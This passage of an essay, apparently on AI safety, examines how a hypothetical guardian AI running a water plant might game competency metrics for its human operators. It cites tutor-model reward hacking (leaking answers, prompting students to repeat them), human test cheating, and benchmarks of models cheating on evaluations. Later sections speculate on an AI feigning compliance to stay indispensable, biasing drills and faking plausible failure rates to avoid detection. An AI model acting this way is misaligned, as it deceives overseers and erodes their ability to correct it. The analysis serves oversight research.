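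They could instead ignore the crew's result and reward only good teaching. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried this, the tutor gave away 3.4% of solutions, but the student's solve rate rose by only 7.6 points. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had more success by rewarding a tutor for eight aspects of teaching, as scored by an AI judge. Its score for not leaking answers, as scored by a separate AI evaluator, rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, and teachers in blind comparisons preferred it to other specialised open tutors. But a good score for teaching does not show how much students learned.

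The 2025 experiment couldn't establish that either. The student model did not change during the conversation, and it solved more problems afterwards only because it could reread the exchange. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper measure of learning would need a later test on different problems, and that they had not tried their tutors on real students.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

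Two of the same researchers helped redesign the test in October 2026. To stop tutors from raising the score by giving answers, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tested the student on a new version of the problem. After a lesson on the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, for example, the test used 34,034. They also replaced everything the tutor had written with "(hidden)" before the test, so that the student could see only its own side of the conversation.

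The student attempted the new version 16 times before the lesson and 16 times after it. If it improved, the gain was

Gain = (share correct after − share correct before) ÷ (1 − share correct before)

A student that went from 4 correct answers to 7 would have a gain of 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25, because it started with 12 questions left to get right.

Macina and colleagues also added two "gates", in which AI judges checked that everything the tutor wrote was correct and that the tutor had not handed over the solution. A tutor that failed either check received a fixed reward of −0.2, whatever the student's gain. Even asking a question that contained the key step counted as handing over the solution, as did naming the key method before the student had tried anything. This second gate resembles the rule in American nuclear drills that a coached success counts as a failure.

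To find out what each part of the design contributed, the researchers trained one small tutor with the full design and three others that each lacked one part. They also compared the tutors' replies with those of human teachers at the same point in recorded lessons, using an automatic scorer that was not used in training.

| Training design | Gain on the new problem | Dialogues in which the tutor handed over the solution | Replies that scored above the human teacher's |
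|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Original problem used as the test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% figure is unreliable because that tutor often used up its word limit on private reasoning and sent the student an empty message, which can't reveal anything.

The student's gain was almost the same in all four rows. Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution twice as often, and an overseer who saw only the gain would not have noticed. The researchers' explanation is that the student gained about 0.24 whether it worked out the answer or copied it. Handing over the solution no longer raised the score, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not discourage it.

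There was only one training run for each design, so another run might give different figures. The choice of test problems adds little uncertainty by comparison. The 95% interval for the rate of handing over solutions was 57% to 65% without the gates and 27% to 35% with them.

This is discouraging for a self-sufficiency metric. Overseers of the water plant could test crews on a new fault, without anything the AI had written for them, and still not know from the results whether it had taught the crews or walked them through the practice sessions. The overseers would also have to watch the practice. Even then, some coaching would probably get through, because the small tutor with both gates still gave away the solution in 31% of dialogues. The largest one did so in 9%, the same as before training.

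Hiding the tutor's words also left a loophole. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the answer still appeared in the student's words. Others sent empty messages and got credit for progress the student would have made alone. The researchers looked for such tricks by reading conversations and having another AI judge estimate how much of the work the student had done. The final rules reject a tutor that asks the student to repeat what it said. At the plant, an AI could similarly have operators repeat each step aloud, and an assessor who heard only the operators would think they knew the procedure.

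Overseers would also have to decide what counts as help. The same untrained model gave away the solution in 29.3% of dialogues in the 2025 study and 92.9% in the 2026 one. A tutor from the 2025 study, trained partly to avoid giving away solutions, did give them away in 83% of dialogues in the 2026 study. The studies used different judges and set up the conversations differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, how honest a guardian AI looks could depend heavily on how overseers define coaching.

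### The loss of support fading

A good teacher gradually gives less help and leaves students to work alone, a practice known as support fading. Support fading is nearly the whole purpose of a self-sufficiency mandate, but Macina and colleagues found that their training removed it.

Macina and colleagues sorted the largest tutor's messages into 13 types before and after training. Most of the changes were good. The share of messages that supplied answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%, and requests for the student to justify its reasoning rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. But the share that asked the student to work independently fell to zero. They attribute this loss to the short scoring period, because each training conversation covered a single problem and ended with a test, while the benefit of working alone builds up over many problems. They did not test this explanation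 by training a tutor with a longer scoring period.

The same thing could happen at the water plant. Suppose the AI leaves a crew to run one treatment line alone for a quarter. The crew makes mistakes and misses some drill practice, which lowers that quarter's pass rate by 10 points, but the experience raises the rate by 3 points in each of the next seven quarters. Over two years, the gains exceed the loss by 11 points. If the overseers judge each quarter separately, an AI that pursues the score will never leave the crew to run the line alone.

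A longer scoring period, such as the eight quarters that American nuclear plants use, would help. It would still miss benefits that came later, and the most valuable effect of leaving people alone might appear only when the AI failed. Overseers could also directly require periods without AI help and check that they took place. This requirement would be a metric too, and an AI could satisfy it by scheduling those periods in the easiest weeks of the year.

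### People who practised with an AI

Simulated students don't get bored, lose confidence or decide to let the tutor do the work, so we need human trials to see how people respond to help. The best known is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. All then took a test without AI.

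KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Pupils with a hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, and scored about the same on the test.

The hint-giving tutor therefore avoided most of the harm, but its practice scores were even more misleading than the chatbot's. A school that judged the tutor by those scores would have thought it more than doubled what pupils could do, though it made no measurable difference to what they could do alone. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, so they couldn't have corrected the school's impression.

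Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) came closer to simulating a sudden AI failure in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had a chatbot that held the solutions and would supply one to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

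Liu and colleagues acknowledge that that first comparison was unfair. They had removed people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could solve those problems by copying its answers. Only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group were removed, compared with 43 of the 163 in the other group, so weaker participants were more likely to remain in the AI group and lower its average.

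The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared and using the results to decide whom to remove. The researchers removed similar shares of the two groups, about 12% and 13%. The difference in solve rates shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not significant. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from how the researchers removed people. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found larger differences. The AI group solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, while the other group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

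| Experiment | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved without AI, never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, corrected version | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% |

In the second experiment, how people used the chatbot seemed to affect how well they did later. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who had not used it. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who did not use it may simply have been more determined.

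A tendency to give up could be dangerous in a crew that has just lost its AI. However, the experiment is weak evidence about how such a crew would behave, because participants received the same payment whatever they answered and skipping a fraction problem harmed no one. Operators trying to restore a town's water would have much stronger reasons to keep trying.

Skilled workers can also learn less when they have AI help. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 participants, mostly junior, completed two coding tasks with or without AI and then took a quiz. The AI group scored 17% lower. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), and the AI group was not significantly faster on average.

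Programmers who used the AI to ask about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. That comparison was not randomised either. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* reports that the programmers who handed over all the coding gained some productivity, so their completion times would have overstated their skill. An error count could also mislead, because the group without AI ran into more errors while working, and The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* notes that these apparently helped them understand the library.

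Other studies have found no harm, or a benefit. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those given hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. Trattner cites a decision-making experiment in which AI improved results while it was available and the researchers detected no later loss of skill. AI help does not inevitably weaken people's skills, but it is impossible to tell whether it has from scores they achieved while using it.

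### When the best assisted scores come from weaker players

In the regressional examples, high scores exaggerated competence but were still a good sign of it. An experiment with the board game Othello found the opposite. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), 111 people played a late-game position with an AI assistant that would give them the best next move on request, then played two similar positions alone. Another 100 people played all three positions without AI.

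People with the AI assistant finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. In the later games, the two groups did about equally well. But among the 97 people in the AI group who finished every game, those who scored higher with the assistant tended to score lower without it (correlation −0.307).

How often people asked for the next move helps explain this. Those who asked more often had higher assisted scores (a correlation of 0.375) and lower unassisted ones (−0.222). People who more often explained their own thinking to the assistant had no advantage while using it, but did better alone (0.358). One player asked "where?!" and then "now?" four times, won the assisted game in 68 seconds, and later averaged 24 discs alone, well below the median of 28.5. Another asked about general strategy and lost the assisted game badly, with 19 discs, but then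 averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best unassisted result in the study.

If crews followed the same pattern and their scores were normally distributed, the 10% with the best assisted scores would average about half a standard deviation below the mean in unaided competence. Overseers who put those crews on call would do worse than if they chose crews at random.

The correlation doesn't prove that asking for moves made anyone a worse player. People with little interest in the game may have asked for more moves and also tried less hard later. On average, the AI group did no worse alone than people who never had the assistant. The finding is therefore better evidence that assisted scores are a flawed measure of skill than that people lost skill, since an assisted score partly measures how much of the work a person has handed to the AI. A drill score would have the same flaw if the AI remained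 available to answer questions.

Most of these trials lasted minutes or a few lessons, and many tested people straight afterwards. Longer studies have had similar results but aren't randomised. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to copy. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems.

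On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, while on unsupervised tests they rose by 85%. A student who started with a 50% chance of answering correctly would then have about a 43% chance when supervised and 65% when not. The supervised estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. A college that relied on unsupervised tests would have concluded that its students were improving. Trattner also cites a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months and estimated that AI use raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam scores.

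These experiments only tested school-type tasks. Restarting a water plant takes teamwork and physical work as well as knowledge, and operators who handle the equipment may remember more than pupils who copy answers. But a guardian AI would take over far more of the work than these chatbots did.

### No hidden aim needed

The tutors in these experiments were AIs trained to maximise a score. Without a penalty for giving away the answer, doing so was the easiest way to get a high reward, and the tutor learned to do it nearly every time. This did not require the tutor to want the student to stay ignorant or to know how the researchers would use the score.

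Giving away answers in the later experiment is even easier to explain, because it earned no extra reward. Developers train most language models to answer questions, and one model that the study had not trained gave away the solution in 98% of dialogues. A tutor that starts with this habit will probably keep some of it unless training penalizes it.

A tutor could have learned to ask the student to repeat the answer without any plan to deceive, although this looks more like cheating. If it did so once by chance and earned a high reward, training would have made the behaviour more common. The rewards and the models' earlier training are enough to explain what happened, but the experiments can't rule out hidden aims because the researchers did not set out to detect them.

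The chatbots in the human trials gave people the answers they asked for, and people learned less as a result. This happened although the chatbots weren't pursuing the learners' scores. A well-meaning guardian AI could likewise cause operators to learn less by promptly answering all their questions throughout the year, even if it held honest drills.

The AI might not learn of its mistake from the operators. In the Othello study, people who had used the assistant felt more successful in the later games than those who had not, although their results were no better. The player who lost with the assistant and then did so well alone complained that it was unhelpful because it kept urging players to think about their opponent's options instead of naming the best move.

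A well-meaning AI that understood this could answer fewer questions each year and leave crews to run parts of the plant alone for weeks at a time, even if the operators complained.

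## Gaming by trainees, trainers and officials

Operators who resented getting fewer answers from the AI could avoid the work in other ways, such as sharing exam questions or asking a supervisor to sign them off for a drill they had missed. Even if a guardian AI's only goal were their competence, it would still depend on people who also want to get home on time, keep their posts and avoid weekend drills for a failure they never expect to see, and those aims are enough to cause adversarial Goodhart.

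### Campbell's law and the cobra effect

The American psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a number for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant use the name Campbell's law for a narrower case, in which nobody offers a reward. Someone knows which metric a regulator will select by, and makes a selection of their own first. Their model has two equations:

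Regulator's metric = regulator's goal + X

Agent's metric = agent's goal × X

X is anything that changes the score without changing the goal. Suppose the AI will put the three crews with the best drill scores on call for the winter, which brings extra pay. All six crews have a true competence of 60, and X is the assessor's leniency, which raises or lowers a score by 10 points. The shift manager who draws up the assessors' rota wants the money to go to three crews of friends. If a friendly crew counts as +1 and any other as −1, the manager's metric is positive whenever a friendly crew gets a lenient assessor or another crew gets a strict one, so the manager arranges the rota that way. The friends score 70, the others score 50, and the AI picks the friends. No assessor has lied, and the manager gains from the rota only because the AI selects by score.

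In a cobra effect, the regulator does offer a reward, which changes what the agent wants:

Agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

The agent then finds a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked, perhaps because it had never varied before. In the colonial story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue, that cause was cobra breeding, and there were more cobras after the bounty than before it.

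At the water plant, operators might game the certificate by copying the answers. Suppose that studying for it takes 20 evenings, copying takes one, and the district offers a bonus that operators value as much as ten free evenings. An operator who weighed only the bonus against the time would never study, but would gain the equivalent of nine evenings by copying. The bonus would produce only false certificates from such operators. If the district raised it to the equivalent of 30 evenings, studying would become worthwhile, but operators would still gain more by copying.

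Operators can also exploit the bonus within the rules by resitting the exam until they pass by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a non-causal cobra effect, because the operator only selects the luckiest result, which worsens the regressional error.

### Perfect scores in the missile force

Nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana used to take three tests a month of about 30 questions each. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders pressed for 100% and in some cases decided promotions on the scores alone. In a Defense Department briefing (2014), Air Force leaders presented the results of an investigation into cheating on these tests.

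Four officers were at the centre of a ring that shared test material by phone, and the messages suggested that the cheating might have gone on for two years. The investigation eventually covered 100 officers, at a base with roughly 200 missile crew members. The evidence supported 79 of the 88 cases that the main inquiry reviewed, although some of those officers had only known about the cheating and kept quiet. The Air Force removed nine leaders for poor supervision, and the base's commander resigned.

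Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who headed the command, said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. They might have wanted them anyway, because a very competent officer would have looked mediocre once a few colleagues were regularly scoring 100% with stolen answers. An honest officer who knew 97% of the material would pass a 30-question test about 99% of the time, but would get every question right only about 40% of the time. The chance of three perfect scores in one month would be about 6%.

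Wilson said investigators had found no cheating at the other missile bases. Reporters at the briefing were sceptical, because investigators there had questioned people but not searched their phones. Wilson also thought the cheating would probably not have happened without the four officers at the centre of it. If so, pressure for perfect scores encouraged the cheating but was not enough to cause it.

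### More training than time

People also falsify records when they are assigned more training than they can finish. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study for the US Army War College, cites a 2002 calculation that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all their required training and paperwork.

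Reported compliance was nevertheless almost always 100%. One captain said that the cleverest soldier in a squad of nine took a short online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another captain walked in on a sergeant printing certificates with soldiers' names on them. In a war zone, one unit's quarterly training on preventing sexual assault was a one-line order over the radio.

Staff officers at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they knew the figures were wrong, and one admitted to submitting such figures before moving there. Because everyone else exaggerated, a commander who truthfully reported 85% would have looked like the only one who had failed.

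Wong and Gerras held group discussions with scores of officers rather than a survey, so their study can't show how common each kind of lie was. But if the required work took 297 days and people had 256, many of the reports of full compliance must have been false, regardless of what anyone remembered.

In 2005, the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found a similar problem at US nuclear sites, where some guards had signed attendance rosters for refresher training they never received. It also found that excessive overtime had left some guards unable or unwilling to complete their fitness training.

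Many of the Army officers had lied to benefit other people, such as soldiers who wanted to go on leave before a deployment. They lied most readily about requirements they considered pointless, but they disagreed about which ones those were. Some thought it acceptable not to report an accidental gunshot, while others considered that a serious breach of discipline. At the water plant, each crew might likewise decide for itself which drills to fake. The longer the AI ran without a fault, the more pointless a manual restart drill would seem, and the more easily operators could justify faking it.

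The AI might also create the overload. Wong and Gerras point out that every leader who adds a requirement sincerely believes in it. An AI that could foresee thousands of ways the water supply might fail would have a good reason for every course it added.

### Tests people can see coming

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium, and its guards practise against mock attacks. In June 2003, computer simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of four exercises. They won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions.

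Current and former guards told the inspectors that such things had gone on since the mid-1980s. They said managers had revealed which building and wall the attackers would target, replaced weaker guards with better-prepared ones, and kept extra armed guards on standby. They also said guards had put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that registered simulated gunshots, to avoid being "killed". The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, denied leaking anything. They said training naturally concentrated on the site's weakest points, as the tests did, and colleagues might have mistaken this for inside information. Wackenhut helped to plan the tests, and its fee depended partly on its performance.

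Examiners can also help people game a test. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the guards who protect the US energy secretary did well on their 2011 and 2012 tests partly because examiners told them when the tests would be, drilled them on the right answers and passed them on sections they had not completed.

A warning can also spread among officials who are not taking the test. In April 2006, undercover investigators began testing security at 14 American airports, using altered boarding passes and false identity documents. Airline security staff noticed them and wrote an email describing their methods and one of the testers. According to the Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), an office of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens passengers, sent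 the text of the email to about 388 TSA staff. A senior official recalled the message 14 minutes later, but at least 187 people read it before or after the recall. Nobody told the investigators, who still had 11 airports to test and could have changed their methods.

TSA denied that anyone had meant to tip off the airports and said the duty officer had been worried about impostors. The inspector general did not believe this, because nobody at TSA had reported any impostors to the police or the FBI. The investigation did not establish whether the warning changed any airport's result. An operator in the next district who saw the assessors' van could similarly spoil an audit trial at the water plant by phoning to warn the staff.

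Completion times can be gamed even when everybody knows about the test, because people can delay the start of the clock. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises research by Bevan and Hood on English hospitals in the 2000s, which had targets for emergency department waiting times. Some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances, and some cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency department. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% said so in a survey. Patients may misremember how long they waited, so gaming may not explain the whole difference.

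People sometimes game a metric by doing worse than they could. Bevan and Hood describe a "ratchet effect" in Soviet industry, where a wise factory director would beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%, since planners might respond to a larger gain by demanding more. If the AI tightened the target after every fast restart, a crew that could finish in two hours might take nearly three. The AI would then underestimate the crew's ability, and the crew would practice working slowly.

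### How the cheating came to light

Two of the largest leaks came to light by chance. The Air Force discovered the missile officers' messages while searching phones in a drug investigation. In August 2012, an inspector at Y-12 found a copy of the guards' written test in a patrol car the night before some of them were due to take it. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), supervisors had already distributed the questions and answers widely. They said they thought the document was a training aid, although its heading identified it as a test.

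Other discoveries took some planning. The manager at Y-12 could compare the guards' victories with a forecast, and the English hospital figures could be checked against what patients said. The accounting firm KPMG Australia introduced new monitoring tools in 2024 and identified 28 cases of staff misusing AI in one financial year, mostly in internal tests, according to HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*. In one case, a partner uploaded training materials to an AI to help answer questions in a course about using AI. The partner was fined A$10,000, according to the Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026).

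Four conditions recur in these cases. Someone's career or pay depended on one number, the work exceeded the time available, the people being tested kept the records or helped run the test, and they could find out its contents beforehand. The investigators mostly started from suspected cheating and did not study comparable units that stayed honest, so we can't calculate how much each condition raises the risk. But the water plant would have at least three of them from the start. Its overseers judge it by a few numbers, its managers help arrange the drills, and everyone knows there will be one every quarter.

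### Lower stakes and fewer courses

A well-meaning AI could begin by making the numbers matter less to the operators. After the Malmstrom scandal, the Air Force kept the 90% pass mark but decided to record only whether an officer passed, and to rely more on watching crews at work. The AI could do the same and abolish the certificate bonus. It would then know less about which crews were best, and crews that could already pass would have less reason to improve. An operator close to the pass mark would still be tempted to cheat. The AI also could not remove pressure from above it. If the overseers dismissed plant managers whose crews fell below 90%, the managers would find ways to pass that pressure on to the crews.

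Cutting the workload would remove the excuse that honest compliance is impossible. Wong and Gerras recommended this, and said leaders should sometimes accept a report of 85%. Ten years later, the Army cut its mandatory training tasks from 24 to 17, according to the U.S. Army's *Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness* (2025). Six of the tasks became optional. The National Guard Association of the United States reports that commanders may now drop training in areas that include battlefield first aid and defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These skills are rarely needed but vital when they are, like almost everything a self-sufficiency mandate covers.

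The AI could instead make time for training by taking over more of the operators' ordinary work. The operators would then take more courses but get even less experience running the plant.

Thomas and Uminsky suggest using several metrics together with people's own accounts, because it is harder to game many measures at once. For example, the AI could ask operators privately whether they felt ready to restart the plant. But each new measure would take up some of the time the AI had saved, unless it replaced an old one.

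### The AI as examiner

Independent marking would address both self-reporting and leaks. The AI might seem the obvious examiner because it could write a different exam for each operator, reveal the questions only at the start, and apply the same standard to everyone. The shift manager would also no longer control the assessors' rota.

To prevent copying, though, the AI would have to catch people doing it. Suppose anyone caught loses the bonus worth 30 evenings and also receives a penalty. If the AI caught one cheat in ten, the penalty would have to be equivalent to more than 160 evenings to make studying the better choice. With a penalty of 30 evenings, the AI would have to catch about one in three. Catching them could require cameras in the exam room and access to operators' private messages, where the Air Force found its evidence.

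Heavy supervision can also hide the weaknesses that a test is supposed to find. Wilson told reporters that constant inspection and testing had alienated the missile crews, and that fear of failure had stopped them from identifying and working on their weaknesses. An operator unsure how to reset a pump might not ask for help if the AI recorded every question.

The greater problem would be that people came to depend on the AI to test them. The 2012 test leaked at Y-12 after inspectors sent it to the site's contractors for checking. Federal security officials at many sites did not know enough about the guards' work to check such a test themselves, so the contractors had to review questions about their own performance. If the AI wrote and marked every exam, people would gradually lose the ability to tell whether it covered the right faults. Even if the AI were honest, they would have to trust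 its verdict on how well they could do without it. After a failure, the district would also have nobody who knew how to examine new operators, and it might need many new operators within months.

The AI could therefore train human examiners and send them to districts other than their own. They would need practice and time, which would add to the workload, and they might go easy on neighbours who would later examine them. But they would not have to test everyone. Wong and Gerras recommend sampling and auditing instead of asking officers to vouch for every minor requirement. If four of the district's 40 certificates were false, a random retest of ten operators would have a 70% chance of including at least one operator with a false certificate.

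Someone would also have to act on the examiners' findings. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that TSA had still not responded to a classified report on undercover checkpoint tests five months after receiving it.

An operator who failed a retest might have cheated on the earlier test or might have forgotten the skill. Examiners could offer retraining in either case and punish only when there is separate evidence of cheating. Operators would then have less reason to fear the retest or to warn each other that examiners were coming.

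## Gaming by the AI

A strategic AI might aim for the plant to have excellent scores and crews who could not run it. Examiners from another district could catch an operator who had copied the answers, but they would have far more trouble catching the AI. It knows more about the plant than they do, and it probably also arranges their travel and keeps the records they check.

### Why an AI might prefer hollow compliance

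The overseers could hardly threaten to switch off an AI that people can't do without. An AI that wanted to keep its position, for whatever purpose, would therefore benefit a little each time an operator forgot how to dose a reservoir. It would still want good scores, because bad ones might lead the overseers to limit its powers or put someone else in charge of the drills.

Another AI might skimp on training because it is expensive. Drills take up staff and spare parts, and the plant runs less efficiently while people practise on it. An AI whose real goal was cheap water would do just enough training to satisfy the overseers. It would provide good training if that became cheap, whereas an AI that wanted to be indispensable would avoid it even if it were free.

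The motive could even be kind. An AI might believe that it will never fail and that manual drills put people at risk for no benefit, and so fake the drills. It would still be a strategic AI, because it would be misleading its overseers to serve a goal they did not set.

These arguments are about incentives. No one has yet observed an AI in charge of a town's essential services acting on any of those incentives.

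### Good behaviour while the AI is weak

The shift manager who skewed the assessors' rota knew that the AI would later select crews by their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of behaviour adversarial misalignment. An agent can do it by making any of the other failures worse. It can make scores depend more on luck, push drills into conditions where scores no longer track skill, or intervene to break the link between scores and skill.

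A guardian AI could do the same when it schedules drills. Suppose it gives easier drills to graduates of a course that leaves crews reliant on the AI. The AI gains nothing until the overseers compare that course with another and adopt it for its higher scores. Overseers who checked each scheduling decision for a direct benefit to the AI would find none.

The blog post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* calls these categories incomplete and too focused on a single agent facing a regulator. The objection applies to the plant, where managers, operators and the AI all affect the scores. The AI could mark every drill honestly and still appoint managers who were likely to cheat, and an investigation would then find only human culprits.

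Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes adversarial Goodhart as the mechanism behind a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong enough. People want an AI that will do what they want forever, but they can only test whether it does so while it lacks the power to take over. An AI with other plans has a strong reason to pass those tests, because passing them gets it more power.

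A guardian AI would be powerful from the start, so its turn might have no clear date. As the operators forgot their skills, the AI would become more powerful relative to them without changing.

### Small choices in every drill

Whoever runs a drill has to choose the fault, the crew, the day and how strictly to mark it. The AI needs some freedom over all of these, if only to avoid dangerous faults and exhausted crews. A strategic AI could make each choice so that it slightly raises the score, and give a sensible reason for it.

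Small advantages add up. Suppose the crews would pass 60% of drills chosen at random, and each of the four choices multiplies the odds of a pass by 1.6. One choice would raise the pass rate to about 71%, and all four would raise it to about 91%, just above the minimum that American nuclear plants have to meet.

The AI would probably not aim for a 100% success rate. The guards at Y-12 aroused suspicion by winning exercises that a simulation had predicted they would lose. An AI that could predict what overseers expected would include a believable number of failures to avoid the same suspicion.

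### Neglect, exploitation and degradation

People often use "gaming" for kinds of behaviour that need different remedies. An AI may neglect whatever the overseers don't measure. For example, it may train crews to restart a plant because somebody times the restart, but ignore the months of operation that would follow. The recorded times are correct, and the overseers can improve matters by measuring more of what the crews need to do.

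An AI may also exploit a flaw in the metric, as the AI tutors did when they raised their students' scores by giving away answers. The score then misrepresents what people can do. The overseers can still find and repair the flaw, but the AI may then find another.

Degradation is more serious because it damages the overseers' ability to measure anything. An AI might redesign the controls so that no human could follow what a crew had done, or let the last human examiners retire. A new metric would not help much if only the AI could tell whether a crew had met it. A well-meaning AI could cause the same damage by accident, so degradation is deliberate only if the AI makes such changes for their effect on the overseers.

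Wang and Huang (2026) make a similar distinction in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their "Goodhart regime", the evaluation system stays fixed and the AI shifts effort from what isn't evaluated to what is. They prove that some neglect is inevitable if the evaluation covers only part of what people value, the AI has limited resources, and the AI responds at least partly to the evaluation.

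Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an AI uses, because tools can fail in combination. If a guardian AI ran 20 systems and every pair interacted, overseers would have to check 20 systems and 190 pairs. Five checks per system, or 100 in total, would cover 48% of these. With 100 systems there would be 4,950 pairs, and the same rate of checking would cover only 10%. The proof assumes that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, which they consider realistic.

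In the Campbell regime, the AI spends some of its resources on making its work harder to assess. Wang and Huang conjecture that an AI switches to this regime above some threshold of capability. As a simplified example, suppose t hours of training raise both competence and the drill score by 2√t points, while each hour spent making drills harder to judge raises only the score, by 0.1 points. An hour of training adds much more than that at first, but only 0.1 points by the 100th hour. An AI with fewer than 100 hours available would therefore spend them all on training. One with 400 hours would train for 100 and use the other 300 to confuse the assessors, which would raise the score by 50 points instead of the 40 from training alone.

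A more capable AI might also be better at confusing people. If each hour spent confusing them earned 0.2 points, the AI would stop training the crews after 25 hours, and they would gain only 10 points of competence instead of 20. Wang and Huang call this a capability trap. They present the switch from training people to confusing them as an economic version of the treacherous turn, because the AI's resources change while its objective stays the same. A score-maximising AI could make the same switch without any hidden goal.

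The threshold is still a conjecture, supported by partial analysis. Wang and Huang argue that the returns from honest work and from manipulation must cross somewhere, but a full proof would need further conditions on how these returns change with capability. They also assume that evaluation never improves as the AI becomes more capable. This is plausible if the AI's work only becomes more complicated, but a capable AI that wanted to help could also build better tests and explain its work to the overseers.

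### How often current models exploit flawed scoring

The closest existing parallel to an inflated drill pass rate comes from cybersecurity. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 AI models 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly, and all but one of them cheated.

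Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The method also shifted from searching the web to probing the system that ran the test.

Rates of cheating differ widely between developers. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in which a model could score well without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which a model had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates below come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами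 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Rate of exploiting the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

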